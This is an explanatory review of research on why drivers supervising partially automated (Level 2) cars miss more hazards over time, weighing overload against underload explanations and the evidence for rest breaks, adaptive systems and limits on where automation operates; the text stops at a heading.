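# Countermeasures against driver overload in partially automated vehicles: rest breaks, overload detection and limits on where automation may be used

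## What a supervising driver has to do, and the three proposed remedies

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver stays responsible for driving safely. Instead of operating the controls, the driver has to watch the traffic and the car, and take over at once when the car makes a mistake. People are bad at this kind of watching over long periods. In 2019 the psychology researchers Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton argued from a simulator experiment that the task overloads drivers. They suggested three remedies: enforced rest breaks, systems that detect overload and adapt to it, and limits on where the automation is available.

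### One motorway drive

Engineers call partial automation Level 2, a label from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could).

When a driver switches on a Level 2 system on a motorway, the car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver's feet are off the pedals, and SAE Update (2022), a periodical from SAE International, points out that some systems also let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The driver's duties are the same either way. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 2 driver still has to detect and classify whatever happens on the road, and also has to supervise the system by monitoring its performance and responding when it does something inappropriate.

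A supervising driver has to notice and respond to three kinds of event that Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton count as automation failures. The system may disengage suddenly, for example when lane markings fade at roadworks and the steering drops out without a chime. It may fail to keep a safe distance, for example by letting the gap to a lorry shrink on a bend, so that the driver has to brake. There may also be a hazard that the system cannot detect, such as a broken-down van standing partly in the lane.

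The van shows why no warning may come. The system can only warn of a problem it detects, and SAE International notes that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. If the software doesn't recognise the van, the car continues towards it at its set speed without sounding an alarm, and only the driver can spot the danger. Drivers can still look away briefly. The same document accepts that they sample the road and glance away to tune a radio or read a sign. However, a driver cannot know beforehand which glance will be dangerous.

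Every Level 2 feature has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to work. In 2022 that typically meant free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather, according to SAE Update, which is why few of the systems looked for traffic lights. According to SAE International, the limits generally reflect what the technology can do, though business considerations sometimes play a part. The definition does not include how much a person can supervise. Features at Levels 3 and 4 prevent their own use outside the ODD, but a Level 2 feature does not have to, and the driver decides whether switching it on is appropriate.

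In conditional automation (SAE Level 3), by contrast, the system performs the entire driving task within its operational design domain (ODD). The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. Much of the published research on drivers and automation concerns Level 3, so its findings need checking before anyone applies them to drivers who must supervise continuously.

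The levels describe roles, so a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they intend the feature to do. Psychologists were studying a version of whether an ordinary person can fill the Level 2 role for an hour at a stretch long before such cars existed.

### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s the British scientist Norman Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators, so he built a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. It did this 12 times in every 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements.

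The task is easy for a minute or two. Mackworth's participants did it for up to two hours. After the first half hour they missed many more skips, and their performance stayed worse, though a break restored it. Some participants received a single telephone call after an hour telling them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. Telling others beforehand to expect more skips at a particular time had no effect.

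Mackworth, who published the work in 1948, used "vigilance" to mean a psychological readiness to perceive and respond. The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's ability to detect rare, unpredictable signals. The size of this decline varies. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, reproduces curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour. In two of them, observers detected roughly 70% of signals at first and a little above 50% after 80 to 120 minutes. In the third, detection fell from about 85% to about 75%.

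It is less certain that these findings apply to driving than the frequent citing of Mackworth suggests. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a prolonged task, and looked for them in 69 vigilance tasks from 39 driving publications. Tasks that consisted of normal driving shared on average only 36% of the features, compared with 64% for tasks that used signals or responses foreign to driving. Part of that gap is due to poor reporting, since the publications left 46% of the features unspecified for the driving tasks. Partial automation probably makes driving more like Mackworth's clock test, because it removes the steering and pedal work and leaves the watching, although a motorway still gives the driver more to look at than a blank white dial.

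### How researchers measure it

A response to a real hazard counts as a hit, and a response to something harmless, such as a car parked safely on the verge, counts as a false alarm. The hit rate alone can mislead, because a driver who brakes for everything will have a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting performance in two. Sensitivity is how well a person tells hazards from harmless events. Response bias is how ready the person is to respond at all. Suppose that each stretch of a drive contains 20 hazards and 400 harmless events, and that the driver's later performance could go in either of two directions:

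| Stretch of the drive | Hits | False alarms | d′ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 16 (80%) | 40 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| Later, if discrimination worsens | 12 (60%) | 40 (10%) | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Later, if reluctance to respond grows | 12 (60%) | 12 (3%) | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Both d′ and A′ are sensitivity scores. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A′ makes do without the normal curve:

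A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)], when H is at least as large as F.

It equals 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. In both later cases the driver misses eight of 20 hazards, which is equally dangerous. But judging by d′, the reluctant driver can still tell hazards from parked cars as well as before, and just needs more evidence before acting.

A′ nevertheless drops for the reluctant driver, from 0.91 to 0.88, which is a known weakness of the score. *The vigilance decrement* cites simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell as bias moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity stayed fixed. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton scored their drivers with A′, so this weakness bears directly on their case for overload.

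Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of the two components changes during a long watch. That year Broadbent and Gregory found only a growing reluctance to report signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour real loss, with sensitivity declining by an average effect size of 0.73 across 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks produce hardly any false alarms. If false alarms cannot fall any further, growing reluctance will show up only as missed signals and will look like lost sensitivity. Later work added the possibility of lapses, moments when the observer stops responding to the task altogether. *The vigilance decrement* argues that several causes operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

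Detection scores do not measure how hard a person is working, so researchers also use self-report questionnaires. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and researchers often treat anything above 50 as a sign of a difficult task. Grier, Warm and colleagues give its test-retest reliability as 0.83 in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. To measure stress, researchers have participants fill in the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, or a shorter related questionnaire, before and after the task. The answers reduce to three factors: worry, distress and engagement (alertness and effort directed at the task). People usually complete the workload questionnaire once, at the end, so it cannot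 show when in the drive the load became too much.

### Two explanations of the decline

Resource theory holds that sustained monitoring uses up limited attentional resources faster than they recover, so observers run short even though they are trying. If that is right, a harder task (more events to inspect each minute, or hazards that might appear on either side of the road) should lower detection and also make it fall sooner and more steeply. The steeper fall would be stronger evidence for the theory, because a harder task can produce more misses from the first minute without depleting anything. Mackworth's telephone call is also somewhat hard for the theory to explain, because a message to try harder does not restore depleted resources, although it might persuade somebody to use what is left.

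According to the underload account, attention drifts because the task demands so little. In one version, which Robertson, Manly and their colleagues put forward in the 1990s, repetition leads the observer to fall into a thoughtless routine and withdraw effort. More to do should then help hold attention, at least up to a point, so an underloaded driver may need extra duties rather than the lighter task an overloaded driver needs.

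Grier and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts experimentally. In their study, 64 students inspected images of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at 20 images a minute, with one part in 20 damaged. Half pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part, a procedure that Robertson's group had designed to induce mindless responding. If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, the second group should have reported less workload. Detection declined in both groups, and their workload scores on the NASA-TLX were almost identical, near the upper end of the scale and far above those of students who had sorted playing cards for four minutes.

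The high workload ratings are decent evidence against the idea that observers put little effort into a vigil, but weaker evidence that they run out of mental resources. Only 16 people in each group completed the workload questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference. People may also find it exhausting to keep their attention on something dull, so high ratings fit resource theory well but don't rule out every form of underload.

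### Overload, distraction, drowsiness and complacency

A driver can miss the broken-down van for reasons that have little to do with overload, and each can arise on the same motorway.

- **Overload:** the driver has watched conscientiously for 40 minutes through fog and merging traffic, is still looking at the road, and fails to pick out the van among everything else that needs checking.
- **Distraction:** the driver is reading a text message when the van comes into view.
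- **Drowsiness:** it is two in the morning and the driver's eyelids are closing.
- **Complacency:** the system has worked faultlessly for three months, so the driver, wide awake and with nothing else to do, has stopped checking the road closely.

These states overlap in practice. A drowsy driver may well pick up a phone to stay awake. Cabrall and colleagues leave open how the concepts relate to one another, but note that a driver can be distracted while fully awake. They also say that observers can detect drowsiness from the eyes, head and face. Overload has no such obvious outward sign in the example above, where the driver's eyes are open and on the road. SAE International treats user monitoring mainly as a countermeasure against misuse, including over-reliance due to complacency. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, however, argued that hazard detection declines even in drivers who do exactly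 what the manufacturer asks of them.

### The three remedies

Their proposals take up a single sentence near the end of the 2019 paper, where they appear as "possible solutions".

The first proposed remedy is enforced rest breaks, with a citation to Helton and Russell (2017). A rest break here is a period in which the driver has no monitoring duty and knows when the break will end. According to resource theory, this gives attention time to recover. Switching the automation off would not qualify, because someone driving by hand still has to watch the road.

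Scerbo (2007) is the reference cited for systems that detect overload and respond to it. The general idea is adaptive automation, which changes its share of the task according to the operator's measured state, performance or situation. In a car, such a system would have to infer from some measurement that the driver is overloaded and then lighten the load, and it could succeed at one of these but fail at the other.

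The remaining proposal is to make automation available only in situations where the demands of the task are manageable. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton gave no source for it. It would add a new kind of condition to the ODD. A stretch of road would have to suit the car's sensors and also keep the monitoring load, the attention needed to watch the road and the automation, within what a person can sustain. To apply this condition, someone would have to determine how much load a person can sustain.

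The case for all three remedies is based on the view that drivers are overloaded. A break might also help a bored driver, since it interrupts the monotony. Restricting the automation to quiet, straight, predictable roads could make boredom worse, because the driver would have even less to look at, and an adaptive system that kept lightening the task could have the same effect. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton did not test any of the three remedies and wrote that further research was needed to evaluate them.

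## Is the supervising driver overloaded or underloaded?

All three remedies assume that supervising a partially automated car takes more attention than a driver can sustain. Good evidence shows that drivers get worse at supervising as a drive goes on. The evidence that overload is the cause is much weaker, and the main experiment behind it used a task far busier than supervising a car on an ordinary motorway. Other researchers have concluded instead that the driver has too little to do, and some have tried giving drivers extra tasks.

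Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's argument for overload has four premises and a conclusion:

- Supervising drivers detect fewer hazards as a drive goes on.
- They also detect fewer when there is more to inspect.
- They lose some of their ability to tell hazards from harmless events, so the decline is more than a growing reluctance to respond.
- They report high workload and distress.
- Therefore overload causes the decline.

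### Two experiments in a simulated car

The team's first experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), had participants sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they detected. Afterwards they rated the work as demanding and distressing. The experiment showed that performance declined but not why, since a bored driver and an exhausted driver would both miss more hazards.

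The 2019 experiment investigated the cause by making the task harder for some drivers than for others. A harder task should worsen overloaded drivers' performance and improve that of underloaded drivers.

Sixty drivers took part for course credit. On average, they were about 20 years old and had held a licence for three and a half years. They handed over their phones and watches, and the researchers did not tell them how long the drive would last. The car drove itself at 60 mph on a straight rural road, in fog that cut visibility to about 53 metres. Most of the grey cars at the junctions had stopped safely, but a few stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one of these, but they never had to brake or steer.

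Half the participants passed 30 stopped cars a minute and half passed 15. Within each half, the cars alternated between left and right for some participants, who therefore knew which side the next car would be on, and appeared on a random side for the others. This made four groups of 15 people. In every group 5.33% of the cars were dangerous, or 16 of the 300 cars in each ten-minute period at the faster rate and 8 of the 150 at the slower rate.

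### Detection does get worse with time

Participants detected significantly more hazards in the first ten minutes than in any later period, with no clear change after the initial drop. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), a press release about the experiment, puts the best success rate in the first ten minutes at close to 88%, so even at their best participants missed about one hazard in eight.

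The decline seems to depend on the automation as well as on time in the driving seat. The same team tested this in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024), where participants watched for unsafely stopped cars while driving either manually or with partial automation. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports that performance in that experiment did not change over time in manual driving, but with the automation on, drivers made more false alarms and became less able to tell hazards from harmless cars.

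Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, made a similar comparison on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, by hand and with each car's Level 2 system on, while doing a detection task. The researchers compared response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more over time with the automation on. Responses also differed between the cars and were slowest in the Volvo. The researchers attributed this to the design of the in-car interfaces.

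This is the best evidence that the decrement also occurs outside simulators, but it doesn't show the cause. In a typical detection task of this kind, the driver presses a button whenever a light, tone or vibration comes on. A slow press could mean that the driver is overloaded or that their attention has wandered. The task also doesn't directly measure how many hazards, such as broken-down vans, the driver would have missed.

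### More to inspect, more misses

In the 2019 experiment, participants who passed 30 cars a minute detected a smaller share of the dangerous ones than participants who passed 15. Participants also did worse when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Both results are evidence against underload, at least within the range of demands the experiment covered, because underloaded drivers should have done better with more to do.

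More misses in the harder conditions do not show that anyone's attention ran out, because a harder task can cause more misses from the start. If performance fell faster over time in those conditions, that would be better evidence of depletion.

Between the first ten minutes and the last, average detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition (30 cars a minute, unpredictable side) and by 6% in the easiest (15 cars a minute, predictable side). Rice University gives the range of declines as 7 to 21%. However, the interaction between time and task demand was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that detection declined more steeply in the harder conditions.

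Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton suggested that they may have had too little statistical power to detect a difference, which is plausible with 15 people in each group. At the slower rate, each ten-minute period contained only eight hazards, so one extra miss moved a participant's score by 12.5 percentage points. Low power would leave the test inconclusive, and this was the test that could have distinguished depletion from ordinary difficulty.

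### Lost sensitivity or growing reluctance

Participants in the 2019 study also made fewer false alarms as the drive went on. They pressed the button less often for both hazards and non-hazards, which looks like a growing reluctance to respond. The researchers thought the practice drive might be responsible. In that drive, 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, almost twice the share in the main drive, so participants may have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted.

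They argued that this could not explain the fall in sensitivity, which they measured with A′. Researchers have traditionally treated a loss of sensitivity as a sign of depleted resources, so the overload argument depends heavily on this result.

The table below gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared. This is the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

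| Measure | Time on task | Number of cars a minute | Predictability of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| False alarms | 0.20 | not significant | not significant |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.06 | 0.08 | not significant |
| Response bias | 0.17 | 0.16 | not significant |

Time on task affected bias much more than sensitivity, and so did the number of cars. Drivers with more cars to inspect were also more reluctant to press the button, so this reluctance probably explains some of the misses that seem to result from higher demand.

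Some of the measured loss in sensitivity may come from the score itself, because A′ can fall when people merely become more cautious, as these drivers did. The researchers also had to adjust the data before calculating A′, because about 14% of the hit rates were perfect and about 11% of the false-alarm rates were zero.

The team's other experiments somewhat support the overload explanation. In the 2018 experiment, false alarms stayed level while hits fell. In the automated drives that Greenlee and colleagues compared with manual driving, false alarms increased. If drivers had grown more reluctant to respond, false alarms should have fallen, so reluctance alone doesn't seem to explain either result. It is still a little worrying that the trend in false alarms was different in each of three similar experiments.

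Research outside driving also casts doubt on the sensitivity premise. Brooks (2024), in *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle*, cites 2021 work by McCarley and Yamani that separated bias shifts, sensitivity losses and lapses of attention, and found little evidence that lost sensitivity contributed to the decrement. Brooks tried to extend this to driving by having people in a simulator respond to high tones and ignore low ones. There was no decrement with or without automation, but the study had only nine participants and four five-minute drives, so this is very weak evidence.

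### High workload ratings

The participants in the 2019 study found the job hard. Their average workload on the NASA-TLX was significantly above the midpoint of 50, as were their ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Their distress rose in all four groups. Engagement fell significantly in the two groups that passed 30 cars a minute but not in the two that passed 15. If boredom were the cause, engagement should have fallen more in the groups that passed fewer cars. However, the groups did not differ significantly when compared directly.

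The workload ratings did not differ between the groups either. Participants who inspected 30 cars a minute in unpredictable places rated the task about as demanding as those who inspected 15 a minute in a regular left-right pattern, but the first group missed more hazards.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton thought the questionnaires were probably not sensitive enough to detect the difference. They also suggested that drivers may not notice when monitoring becomes more demanding, and so don't notice their own performance getting worse. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) offers some recent evidence of poor self-awareness. It describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, while overestimating their own awareness and readiness to respond.

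But if drivers are poor judges of how much a task demands of them, as this explanation assumes, their high ratings are weaker evidence that they are overloaded.

### How far the experiment was from a motorway

Even if every premise held in the simulator, concluding that drivers on real roads are overloaded would be a large step, because the experiment was much busier than supervising a partially automated vehicle on the road.

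At 60 mph, participants met a hazard about every 0.6 miles at the faster rate and every 1.25 miles at the slower one. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of an automated vehicle on real roads whose driver had to interact with it only once every 150 to 250 miles. Hazards in the experiment were at least 120 times as frequent as those interactions. Participants also had to judge the harmless cars, and at the faster rate they had to judge 1,200 cars in 40 minutes.

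Each car was also on screen for only 325 milliseconds, so a driver who glanced at a mirror at the wrong moment would miss it. A real van stays in view until the driver reaches it, so there is usually time for a second look. Few Level 2 systems would have been within their design domain on a foggy rural road with a junction every few seconds.

The researchers used more frequent hazards because they modelled the task on traditional vigilance experiments, and because a hazard every 200 miles would have produced almost no data in 40 minutes. They acknowledged that other settings, such as curved roads or dense motorway traffic, might give different results.

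How often events occur matters particularly when judging whether a driver is overloaded or underloaded. McWilliams and Ward describe the relation between mental load and performance as an upside-down U, with people doing badly under too little load, well under a moderate amount and badly again under too much. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton compared 15 inspections a minute with 30, and drivers did worse at the higher rate. This would be expected if both rates are past the top of the curve, but we could then learn little from this result about someone on an empty motorway, who may have too little load.

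### The case for underload

McWilliams and Ward consider the supervising driver underloaded. Their review covers 20 papers on automated driving, though they use "partially automated" more broadly than SAE does and include Levels 1 and 3. They argue that motorway driving is already monotonous, with little scenery and few reasons to respond, and that automation removes most of the remaining tasks.

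Underload could harm detection in two ways. In mind-wandering, the driver's attention moves to thoughts unrelated to driving, perhaps to relieve boredom. In passive fatigue, an undemanding task wears down attention, because staying attentive takes effort when nothing happens.

The concept of passive fatigue brings the overload and underload accounts closer together, since McWilliams and Ward, like Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, describe attentional resources as running down. The two groups disagree about whether the task is too demanding or not demanding enough, and so about whether adding to it would help. Finding that a driver's resources are depleted would therefore not show which account is right.

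The evidence for underload comes partly from comparisons with manual driving. In several of the reviewed studies, drivers reported lower workload after automated drives than after manual ones, and their engagement fell more. In one simulator experiment, a parked van pulled out in front of the participant's car, and drivers who had been supervising reacted more slowly than those who had been steering. Another study measured the P300, a brain response that is weaker when a person pays less attention to an event. It was weaker under automation even though the drives lasted only five minutes, which seems too short for a demanding task to exhaust anyone.

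In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (Körber, Cingel and colleagues, 2015), twenty people supervised a simulated car on a six-lane motorway for 42.5 minutes. Their blinking and pupil size changed in ways that the researchers took as signs of fatigue, and the participants reported more mind-wandering towards the end. However, their reaction times did not get significantly slower. The study therefore supports the idea that a driver can tire without doing much, but it does not show that this made anyone worse at responding. McWilliams and Ward suggest that such studies may find no slowdown because the reaction task gives the driver something to do, which may relieve the underload it is meant to detect.

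Jalal Eddine and colleagues asked where a supervising driver's spare attention goes. Twenty-seven people drove a simulated motorway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards each time. They were not told that a memory test would follow. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos afterwards. An overloaded driver should have little attention left for advertising, so this shows that the drivers had attention to spare. However, the study did not test busy traffic. The road was straight, with no vehicle ahead and only 25 oncoming ones in ten minutes.

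Greenlee and colleagues' comparison of manual and automated driving also does not fit well with a simple version of overload. The manual drivers had to do everything the supervising drivers did and control the car as well, yet their performance held up. A defender of resource theory could reply that steering is largely automatic for a practised driver and that watching for somebody else's errors is what drains attention. That may be right, but it would mean that the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much attention they use.

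The evidence for underload also has weaknesses. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 23 people use an automated prototype on a test track, with 17 minutes each of manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. Workload ratings were clearly lower at Level 3, where participants did not have to supervise, than in either of the other modes, but did not differ significantly between Level 2 and manual driving. The participants had never used an automated car before, so they may have supervised more carefully than experienced owners would. The results still suggest that having to supervise keeps the load up, and that some evidence of underload comes from mixing Level 2 with more capable systems.

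*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that people who kept their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, drifted into sleep more often and had more lapses of attention when supervising a self-driving car than when driving by hand. The paper's preferred explanation is that many people are short of sleep and that steering a car normally hides it. Making the task easier or harder may do little good for a driver who needs sleep.

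Recent work has not settled the question. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, still call it a hypothesis that automation reduces the demands of driving, and they say that either too much or too little workload can harm vigilance. McWilliams and Ward note that researchers have attributed the same measurements, such as slower responses and longer blinks, to different causes. A better test would vary the number of events from almost none, as on a quiet motorway, to the rates used in 2019. If the upside-down U is right, detection should be worst at both ends of that range.

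### Giving the driver more to do

Another way to separate the accounts is to add a task and see whether it helps.

*Boring but Demanding* (Mishler and Chen, 2023) brings together earlier studies from outside partial automation, in which adding a second task sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a short voice exchange every 15 minutes. Other drivers did better on long, dull drives when they answered trivia questions or played word-association games. Air traffic controllers stayed vigilant when they had to click on each aircraft that entered their airspace. But when people watching a screen for a rare letter also had to hold words or positions in memory, their performance declined faster. Mishler and Chen noticed that the helpful tasks were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones were continuous and competed with the watching.

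They then ran their own experiment on partial automation, in which 117 licensed drivers, about 20 years old on average, watched a 45-minute video of the road from a simulated car. An oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and 68 of these crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to press the space bar each time one did.

A control group had no other task. The other two groups heard eight recorded yes-or-no questions at unpredictable moments and answered aloud. One got easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other got questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look at the scene to answer.

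If drivers are overloaded, both kinds of question should make the decrement worse, and the road questions should do more damage because they compete for the eyes. If drivers are underloaded, both should help, and the road questions should help more because they are more engaging. Neither prediction came true:

| Group | Hazards detected | Average number missed, out of 68 | Sensitivity (A′) |
|---|---|---|---|
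| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 | 0.978 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 1.4 | 0.987 |
| Road questions | 94.5% | 3.7 | 0.978 |

The general-knowledge group slipped a little after the first quarter of the drive and then held steady, while the other two groups kept getting worse until the third quarter. Response times, however, rose from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive. The questions made no significant difference to this slowing or to workload ratings.

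Mishler and Chen concluded that depletion and disengagement both contribute. They think the questions helped by making people more alert, but the road questions also used visual attention that the main task needed, so the two effects cancelled out. This explanation is reasonable, but neither theory had predicted the result. Mishler and Chen also suggest that a question may give drivers a short break from their own stray thoughts.

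There are reasons not to build this into a car yet. Participants detected almost 99% of hazards in the first quarter, so the differences amount to two or three hazards per person. The effect on response bias grew significantly over time but the effect on sensitivity did not, so the questions may mainly have kept people willing to press the space bar. The researchers also made sure that no question coincided with a hazard, which a car cannot do because the hazards that matter are the ones its software has failed to detect.

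Spoken traffic messages would be a more natural addition than a quiz. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues tested them with 39 drivers in a simulator (*Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, 2024). The car controlled its speed while the participants steered, which makes it Level 1. Each participant drove for about 90 minutes, and for half of that time a voice read out the text on electronic road signs. Participants had to take over when a sign announced a problem that required a lane change, and to brake when the car ahead really slowed down.

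With the voice, participants responded to the signs from 158 metres away on average, compared with 67 metres without it. Some of that gain arose because the voice started before anyone could read the sign. The evidence that the messages made drivers more alert in general is weak. Spoken messages had no significant effect on how well or how quickly participants responded to the car ahead, or on how much their minds wandered. People who had the spoken messages in their first drive did brake faster overall, by about a third of a second, and the researchers took this as a sign of lasting alertness. But the two groups already differed in their tendency to mind-wander before the experiment began, so the messages may not have caused the faster braking.

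### What each diagnosis means for the remedies

The supervising driver is probably overloaded on some stretches of road and underloaded on others. Someone supervising through fog and merging traffic may have too much to check, and half an hour later may have almost nothing to check on an empty motorway. The 2019 experiment is closer to the first situation, but the three remedies would have to work in both.

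Whether the driver is overloaded or underloaded affects what they should do during a rest break and when they should take it. An overloaded driver needs time without demands, and sooner in difficult conditions. An underloaded driver needs a change, so a conversation might work as well as sitting quietly, and would need it most on the dullest roads. A driver who recovers after a rest could therefore have been either overloaded or underloaded.

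A wrong diagnosis would do more harm in an adaptive system, because overload and underload call for opposite responses. If a car mistook a bored driver's slow reactions for overload, and responded by silencing messages and taking over more of the work, it would make the problem worse. An adaptive system would therefore have to detect that the driver is failing and also identify why. Researchers have struggled to identify the cause even with brain recordings and eye trackers.

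If drivers are overloaded, limits on where automation is available would need to set a maximum monitoring load. That would be a reason to exclude fog, busy junctions and heavy merging traffic, even where the car's sensors can handle them. If drivers are underloaded, the limits would also need to set a minimum load, or cap how long the automation can run without anything for the driver to do. A minimum load would be hard to accept because it would rule out the quiet, straight motorways where the automation works best.

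## What a rest break restores

A short rest can help people who are watching for rare signals. After a minute or two off, they respond faster than people who carried on, and in some experiments they also get better at telling targets from harmless events. Some of the best-known experiments lasted only a few minutes, so it is much less clear how long the benefit lasts or how often a driver would need to stop. Airport baggage screeners have been studied over longer periods. European rules normally require them to take a break from X-ray images every 20 minutes, but their detection mostly holds up for much longer than that.

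### What counts as rest

*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on breaks, does not count a waiting period as a break if people have to stay vigilant and cannot fully let go of the task. It also notes that under labour law, employees on a break neither have to work nor have to be ready to work. A driver who sits back with folded arms but must still step in if the car drifts is not on a break by either standard.

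The person also needs to know when the break will end. If someone is watching a screen for faint dots and it goes blank, with no indication of when the dots will return, they have reason to keep watching. They are then still doing the task, with an unusually long gap between signals. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, suggest this as one reason breaks have sometimes failed to help.

In a car, the message "relax for now" would have the same problem. "Nothing to do until junction 14, in 12 minutes" would give the driver a real break if something else were reliably monitoring the road, which a Level 2 system cannot guarantee.

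People plausibly need to know when a rest break will end, but Helton and Russell did not test this. Everyone who rested in their 2015 experiments saw a countdown, so we can't tell how much worse an open-ended break would have been.

### Rest compared with other interruptions

In the first experiment, 266 students watched a small black oval flash 50 times a minute to the left or right of a central cross. They had to press the space bar when it appeared 25 millimetres from the cross and ignore it when it appeared 20 millimetres away. Eight of every 44 ovals were targets.

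After 1.76 minutes, one group rested for another 1.76 minutes. A second group spent that time on a different vigilance task, looking for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds. The remaining students continued the oval task. Everyone then did a final 53 seconds of the oval task.

| During the interruption | Sensitivity (A′) before | Sensitivity (A′) after | Response time before | Response time after |
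|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 499 ms | 517 ms |
| Letter search | 0.910 | 0.886 | 505 ms | 538 ms |
| No interruption | 0.908 | 0.883 | 490 ms | 560 ms |

Sensitivity rose only in the group that rested. These students still responded 18 ms more slowly than before, but those who had continued the task slowed by 70 ms. Switching to the letter search reduced the slowing but did not raise sensitivity. The changes in sensitivity are small, and a shift in response bias could explain part of them.

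The second experiment tested a more specific prediction of resource theory. If watching uses up particular mental resources, interruptions that use less of them should help more. Spotting the ovals requires sustained attention and memory for positions. Helton and Russell added two short memory tasks. In one, students saw four letters and then judged whether a further letter matched any of them, which requires neither sustained attention nor memory for positions. In the other, they saw three dots and then judged whether a circle marked the position of one of them, which does require memory for positions. The letter search requires sustained attention but not memory for positions.

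So rest should help most, followed by letter memory, then dot memory and letter search in either order, with no interruption last. This time 521 students worked for about three and a half minutes before the interruption.

| During the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Letter memory | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Letter search | +0.004 | +25 ms |
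| Dot memory | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| No interruption | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Across all the students, sensitivity had fallen from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption. In those who rested, it then rose to 0.913, which looks like a full recovery, though the researchers measured it for only another 1.76 minutes.

Both columns fit the predicted order. Five conditions can be ordered in 120 ways and the theory allowed two of them, so a random order would fit one time in 60. Rest came first, which is fairly good evidence that boredom isn't the whole explanation, because, as Helton and Russell point out, it is hard to see why a countdown would be more stimulating than a memory game.

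The evidence that shared resources matter is weaker, because it depends on the order of the three conditions ranked between rest and no interruption. If rest comes first and no interruption last, the other three can fall in only six orders. Two of those fit the shared-resources explanation, so the probability of a match by chance is one in three. The gain in sensitivity after the letter memory task also narrowly missed statistical significance.

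Helton and Russell's 2017 follow-up, which Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton cited, had six conditions. People rested, carried on, or did one of four memory tasks, which were verbal or spatial and either easy or hard. The easy tasks had them compare each item with the one before it, and the hard tasks with the one three places back. Rest again worked best and carrying on worst. Of the 720 possible orderings of the six conditions, two were consistent with the theory, and the results matched one of them. With the top and bottom places fixed, the probability of a match by chance was one in 12, which is stronger evidence than in 2015 but still not overwhelming.

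The two researchers concluded that rest is the best countermeasure and that any activity that replaces it should have as little as possible in common with the main task. By that reasoning, listening to a podcast would be a better break for a driver than playing a racing game.

### Whether a change is as good as a rest

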